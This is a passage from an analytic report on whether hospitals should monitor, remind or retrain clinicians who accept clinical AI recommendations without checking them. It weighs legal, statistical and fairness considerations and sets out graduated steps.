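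A lawyer who obtained a doctor's flag for overtrust would still have to persuade the judge to admit it. US courts generally do not allow evidence that someone was careless before to prove that she was careless this time. They do allow evidence of habit, meaning a regular response to a repeated situation, and accepting 400 AI drafts in a row without edits could look like a habit. The doctor's lawyer could answer that a vigilant doctor might well have the same record if the drafts rarely contained errors.

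The flag may be more damaging to the hospital. In many states, patients can sue a hospital for failing to supervise its doctors, and a flag that nobody followed up would help show that the hospital knew of a possible danger. Some hospitals might choose not to monitor for fear of creating such evidence. Those that do monitor should decide beforehand who will investigate each flag and by when, and record the clinicians they cleared as well as those they retrained.

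## When monitoring, reminders and retraining are warranted

The law leaves most hospitals free to decide whether to flag clinicians for overtrust, so the decision depends mainly on whether patients would be better off. Hunter and colleagues want to identify and correct clinicians who don't check AI output. Other writers think that nobody can check such output reliably for long, and that hospitals should stop depending on it. A few expect clinicians to harm more patients by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. Which view is right depends on the AI system and the strength of the evidence against the clinician.

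### The case for monitoring individuals

If a clinician approves AI output without reading it, her patients lose a safeguard they were counting on. Suppose each clinician in the 500-clinician hospital group makes 2,000 decisions a year with an AI that is wrong 2% of the time. A clinician who never checks passes on all 40 wrong recommendations, while a vigilant colleague who catches 70% of them passes on 12. If a hospital could easily identify the clinician who never checks, it would struggle to explain to her patients why it hadn't tried. A hospital can also act quickly, because a senior colleague can talk to a doctor the same day, while a vendor may take years to redesign its software.

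Hunter and colleagues would start with a warning, order a course only if the clinician kept missing errors, and change the decision process or remove the AI if many colleagues had the same problem. Each further failure is new evidence, so the hospital has much better grounds for ordering a course than it had for the warning. A perfect acceptance record over 100 cases gave a 31% chance that the clinician never checks. If she then accepts another 100 recommendations in a row, the chance rises to about 65%, since few vigilant clinicians would do this twice. If a clinician misses three planted errors, and three more after a warning, the chance that she isn't checking is about 99%, provided that the errors are varied enough for the misses to be independent.

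Uncritical acceptance can also harm other clinicians' patients if the AI learns from how people respond to it. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes training clinical AI on overrides and considers a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them. Her acceptances contain almost no information, but the training method initially counts them as endorsements, which pushes the system towards whatever it already recommends. This is a good reason to identify such clinicians, though the developer could solve the problem without retraining them, by giving their acceptances less weight.

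The main weakness of this case is that nobody has tested the sequence as a whole, or shown that overtrust is a lasting trait.

### The case for changing the system

Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describe a doctor who sees what she judges to be a harmless cyst on a patient's thyroid ultrasound. An AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the result, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool turns out to be right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this arrangement shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. It works only if doctors who are already short of time can care for patients and also reliably catch complex software's errors.

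Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, likewise consider vigilance an unreliable safeguard and suggest ways to design clinicians' work to support it. Sri Adusumalli, an executive at Penn Medicine, told the April 2026 conference covered by Becker's Hospital Review that depending on human reviewers is "not sustainable", partly because there are too few of them. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, argue that time pressure and institutional constraints often turn review into cursory approval.

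If most people in a clinician's position would eventually stop checking the AI's output, retraining one who has stopped would leave her and everyone else working under the same conditions.

The law professor Price (2025) adds in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that some faults are hard to see from the bedside. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises one of his examples, an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others. It had learned to detect features of the original hospital's surroundings instead of patients' symptoms. Someone who compares results across hospitals can discover this, but a doctor looking at one result cannot.

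In the short term, Price advises giving clinicians clear and limited roles, with training and continued monitoring. In an interview with Michigan Law, he distinguishes a doctor who explains an AI result kindly to a patient from one who double-checks that it is accurate. A hospital that never told its doctors which role it wanted has little basis for flagging them. In the long term, he wants regulators to test AI tools with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts to audit random samples once the tools are in use. He wants this partly to improve access to care, since a tool that needs an ophthalmologist to check its work doesn't help a town without one.

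Arithmetic for the hospital group supports this position more strongly than any of these writers' examples. The 50 clinicians who never check would pass on 2,000 wrong recommendations a year. The 450 vigilant clinicians would pass on 5,400, because there are nine times as many of them and each still misses 30% of the errors. Turning every non-checker into a vigilant clinician would prevent 1,400 of these 7,400 errors. Cutting the AI error rate by a fifth, from 2% to 1.6%, would prevent 1,480, and the hospital would not need to identify which clinicians fail to check.

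However, hospitals often can't improve the AI themselves. Price acknowledges that smaller hospitals lack the staff to test it, and that humans will remain in the loop for a long time. A radiologist who signs reports without opening the images endangers patients however the system is designed.

### The case against pressing clinicians to override

In August 2026, the medical journal JAMA published an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and three co-authors, who think that human correction may soon make medical AI worse. Their central claim, quoted in Medical Economics, is that when AI alone consistently outperforms humans alone, it also outperforms humans and AI together. In an extract published by Khosla Ventures, they write that medicine is rapidly approaching this point in five kinds of cognitive work, including managing chronic diseases. According to Axios' *Doctors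 argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), Emanuel and his co-authors expect AI to be ready to work autonomously on some tasks by 2030.

A simple formula shows how careful review can do harm. With the symbols used earlier for the AI error rate (e), the detection rate (d) and the share of correct recommendations that the clinician rejects (f), review makes decisions more accurate only if

e·d > (1 − e)·f

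A clinician who catches 70% of an AI's errors and rejects 1% of its correct recommendations can improve or worsen decisions, depending on how often the AI is wrong. If it is wrong 2% of the time, she raises the share of right decisions from 98% to 98.4%. If it is wrong 0.5% of the time, she lowers the share from 99.5% to 98.9%. These figures assume that catching an error leads to a right decision and that rejecting correct advice leads to a wrong one. At the lower error rate, patients would do better with a colleague who accepts every recommendation, and a hospital that retrained that colleague for overtrust would be retraining the wrong person. The first clinician's review would still be worthwhile if a missed AI error did at least three times as much harm as a rejected correct recommendation.

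The mammography pilot and the trial by Goh and colleagues fit this argument, because in both the AI alone did better than the clinicians who used it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* warns of a related problem, that developers required by regulation to counter automation bias may decide it is legally safer to encourage too many overrides than too few.

These results come from selected images and written cases. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that AI alone can beat doctors who use the same AI on complex reasoning tests, but says these tests don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. A patient in a clinic may leave out a symptom that a written case would mention. One of the JAMA authors, Vinod Khosla, founded Khosla Ventures, which invests in health care AI, so he would benefit if health systems accepted the argument.

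John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios that physicians have to be in the loop, and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. His doubt is about what patients want and doesn't answer the claim about accuracy. Practical obstacles may matter more for now. The medical reference service epocrates notes that payment, regulation and liability rules are still written for care supervised by a human.

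The JAMA argument does not yet justify removing clinicians from most decisions. But a hospital that knows only how often its clinicians accept AI advice cannot tell whether more overrides would help its patients. It should find out before asking clinicians to override the AI more often.

### What one flag is worth

The benefit of acting on a flag can be estimated by multiplying five numbers:

errors prevented per flagged clinician per year = chance that the flag is right × decisions per year × AI error rate × detection lost through overtrust × share of the loss that the measure restores

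If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases, flagging a clinician for overtrust because they agreed with it in all of 100 cases is correct 31% of the time. If clinicians make 2,000 decisions a year, overtrust cuts the share of AI errors they catch from 70% to zero, and a reminder or retraining restores a fifth of that loss, then acting on the flag would prevent 0.31 × 2,000 × 0.02 × 0.7 × 0.2, or about 1.7, errors per flagged clinician per year. With an AI error rate of 0.5%, the same flag is correct only 14% of the time, and acting on it would prevent about 0.2 errors per flagged clinician per year.

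The assumption that a measure restores a fifth of the loss is generous. The measure would have to raise the detection rate by 14 percentage points, more than twice the 6.2-point average effect of feedback in the latest Cochrane review. With an effect of 6.2 points, the first result falls from 1.7 to about 0.8.

Time is the easiest burden to compare, and the time saved is the best argument for starting with a light response. If every flagged clinician took the 20-hour course used in the Pakistani trial, training would take about 12 hours per error prevented at the 2% error rate and about 100 hours at the 0.5% rate. A half-hour conversation with a colleague takes an hour of staff time, counting both people. Even if it achieved only the average effect of feedback, it would take about 1.3 hours per error prevented at the 2% rate.

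**Wrongful flags** burden clinicians who did nothing wrong. For every five errors it prevented, the hospital would wrongly flag about two vigilant clinicians at the 2% error rate and more than 20 at the 0.5% rate.

**Rejecting good advice** could outweigh both. If the measure makes flagged clinicians reject an additional 1% of correct recommendations, each will reject about 20 more a year. The table shows how much worse a missed AI error would have to be than a rejected correct recommendation for patients to benefit overall. It also includes clinicians flagged for missing all three planted errors, a flag that is right about 80% of the time.

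| Reason for the flag | AI error rate | Errors prevented per flagged clinician per year | How many times worse a missed error must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect record over 100 cases | 2% | 1.7 | 11 |
| Perfect record over 100 cases | 0.5% | 0.2 | About 100 |
| Missed three planted errors | 2% | 4.5 | 4 |
| Missed three planted errors | 0.5% | 1.1 | 18 |

A missed brain bleed may well be 11 times worse than an unnecessary second look at a normal scan, but it is much harder to believe that a wrong sentence in a drafted email is 100 times worse than a discarded good one. The 1% is also an assumption. A measure that taught clinicians to recognise bad advice without making them doubt good advice would not need to be justified by such ratios, but no study has measured whether reminders or retraining after a flag have this effect.

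### How clinicians may respond to monitoring

The estimate doesn't account for clinicians changing their behavior to avoid a flag. If the rule flags anyone who accepts every recommendation, a clinician who never checks can avoid it by rejecting one in every 100 at random. If all 500 clinicians in the hospital group did this, at the 2% error rate they would reject 9,800 correct recommendations a year and catch 200 errors by luck. Acting on the flags would have prevented about 280 errors.

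Token overrides, which clinicians make only to look independent, do little harm when the change is trivial, such as moving a comma in an email. They matter more when a nurse dismisses a sepsis alert. They also make the override log useless, because the hospital can't tell which overrides reflect real disagreement. An AI that learns from overrides would learn from the token ones too. The hospital can remove most of the incentive to make them by never setting a target for overrides, and by scoring clinicians on how they respond to advice that the hospital knows is right or wrong.

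Monitoring may also encourage **defensive practice**, in which doctors act to protect themselves from blame. If the thyroid doctor fears a lawsuit for overriding the AI and a flag for accepting its advice too often, it may be safest for her to refer the patient for another test whatever she believes, which takes up the patient's time and causes worry. In a commentary described in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, Christopher Myers and two co-authors argue that doctors already face an almost superhuman burden, because they must avoid both relying on wrong advice and ignoring right advice. They cite research in which people consistently held physicians more liable than hospitals, vendors or regulators for bad outcomes involving AI. Shefali Patil, one of the co-authors, makes the same point in *Medical Economics*, which calls the doctor's position a "no-win" scenario.

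Myers and colleagues want health care organisations to take on more of the work. They suggest that hospitals supply checklists, track outcomes to learn where the AI helps and where it fails, and share the results with doctors. This information would help careful and careless clinicians alike, and hospitals could share it without accusing anyone.

Clinicians may also lose trust in their managers. The training material in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) includes a fictional case that resembles a badly run programme against overtrust. A company uses software to score how likely its employees are to fall for fraudulent emails. The software scores an executive assistant with 20 years' service at 90 out of 100, partly because she answers her superiors quickly and follows procedures. Her manager then excludes her from a committee. Nobody had told her that the score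 could be used this way, and she cannot appeal. The company points to a 19% fall in clicks on its test emails and says the software is working as intended.

The invented case shows how a programme can meet its own target and still treat someone unfairly, though not how often this happens. The assistant would have had less reason to object if the company had announced the possible consequences in advance and let her challenge the score. A hospital should do both, and it should promise in writing not to use the records to judge productivity, which will matter to clinicians who have read about Cigna's treatment of Debby Day.

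Distrust can also discourage clinicians from reporting AI errors, which hospitals depend on them to do. A doctor who expects to be asked why she missed an earlier error has a reason not to report a new one.

### Conditions for each step

The harm an error can do limits what any measure can achieve. If one accepted error in 20 seriously harms a patient, acting on a perfect acceptance record prevents one serious harm a year for about every 12 clinicians flagged when the error rate is 2%, or about every 100 when it is 0.5%. Monitoring individual clinicians isn't worth the trouble for an AI that drafts appointment reminders. If the AI recommends drug doses, even a weak flag can justify reviewing a clinician's cases, but not retraining her.

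The clinician must also be able to check the output. In a commentary summarised by Duke Health's *Comment*, van de Sande and colleagues name four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. A course can supply only the knowledge. If a doctor has 20 seconds for each scan, or if her department treats every override as an obstruction, her employer has to change that first. Basic fairness also requires this, because it is wrong to discipline someone for failing at a task she had no real chance to do well.

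Next, the hospital needs evidence that human review improves on the AI alone. It can take a random sample of cases, have experts establish the right answers without seeing the AI output, and compare the AI's accuracy with that of the clinicians who used it. If the clinicians did worse, asking them to override the AI more often would probably hurt patients. The hospital should then find out which kinds of cases clinicians handle better than the AI and have them focus on those. Some state laws require a human decision, so the hospital may have to keep the review even where it adds little accuracy.

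A more burdensome response should require stronger evidence of overtrust. An acceptance rate is enough to start a private conversation. A compulsory response can be justified if the clinician repeatedly missed planted errors or viewed the output too briefly for anyone to have read it.

Comparing a clinician's results with those of colleagues helps show whether a problem is personal or shared. Under the earlier assumptions, about two or three people in a department of 20 would miss all three planted errors. If ten did, the most likely causes would be the software, the workload or the department's habits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, all of which colleagues usually share.

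Comparing colleagues is not enough, because a whole group can share a bias. *Learning from Disagreement* gives a hypothetical example of clinicians whose organisation has taught them to refer too few patients to heart specialists. When they override the AI's advice to refer, it learns to give that advice less often, and patients who need a specialist go without one. The paper recommends comparing decisions with clinical guidelines and watching for recommendations that the system has stopped making.

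| Step | When it is warranted |
|---|---|
| Monitor the group's detection rate | A missed error could seriously harm a patient |
| Talk to the clinician privately | Her record is unusual for her caseload and the AI error rate, and she is able to check the output |
| Send a reminder notice | Review improves on the AI alone, and the notice can show her specific errors that she accepted |
| Require retraining | Strong evidence has persisted after a reminder, few colleagues show the same pattern, and she lacks a skill that training can teach |
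| Redesign or withdraw the tool | Many colleagues miss the same errors, or nobody can check the output in the time available |

A hospital does not have to follow these steps in order. If many clinicians miss the same error, it should skip the reminders and change the tool straight away. If a log shows that a radiologist has been signing reports without opening the images, the hospital should have a second reader check her reports that day, and investigate afterwards.

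Redesign need not be expensive. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) recommends showing confidence levels and requiring clinicians to confirm a recommendation explicitly before it enters the medical record. Clinicians could easily start confirming without thinking, so a hospital would have to test whether this step helps. Hussain and colleagues cite research in which telling people what to do biased their decisions more than describing the evidence did, so in their own study they showed physicians a predicted outcome for each treatment and left the choice to them.

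### Before mandatory retraining

Mandatory retraining is the most severe measure aimed at an individual, and little evidence supports it. Hussain and colleagues cite research suggesting that training does not reliably eliminate automation bias, even among experts. Before ordering retraining, a hospital should review the clinician's cases, ask for her explanation, and check her workload and the interface she uses. It makes sense to check the workload and interface first, because a fault there affects every user.

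Prégent and Grinbaum's training material describes an invented radiology project in which the AI writes the report when it is more than 95% confident that a chest X-ray is normal, and the radiologist can accept it with one click. The screen shows the draft and the confidence score but none of the findings behind them. The hospitals hope to handle up to 40% of reports this way. A radiologist who accepts these reports in a few seconds is using the system as its designers intended, so a course on vigilance would contradict the system's design. The measures that Prégent and Grinbaum list include interfaces that discourage hasty approval and systems that do not penalise users for questioning the AI.

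The case review should concentrate on recommendations that were wrong. For the family doctor who sent 400 AI drafts unchanged that winter, a colleague could check all 400 against the patients' notes. At a minute each, this would take less than seven hours, about a third as long as a 20-hour course. If 2% of the drafts were wrong, the colleague would find about eight errors. If none were wrong, the hospital would have no grounds for retraining her, though it still wouldn't know whether she read the drafts.

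She may be able to explain the record. Perhaps she deletes poor drafts and writes her own replies, which the log doesn't count. She may have approved the drafts at ten at night because her clinic gives her no time for messages during the day, or she may not have known that the assistant sometimes gets doses wrong. Extra time during the day would solve the first problem, and a two-minute conversation about the dosing errors would solve the second. She should see the evidence before she answers, and someone other than the manager who flagged her should make the decision.

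Retraining has a clear purpose if a clinician had time to check the AI's drafts and could easily open the notes, but still sent drafts with errors that most of her colleagues would have corrected. The course should use the kinds of error she missed. Afterwards, the hospital should give her a mix of correct and incorrect drafts in a simulated inbox, to see whether she has learned to tell them apart or just sends fewer drafts.
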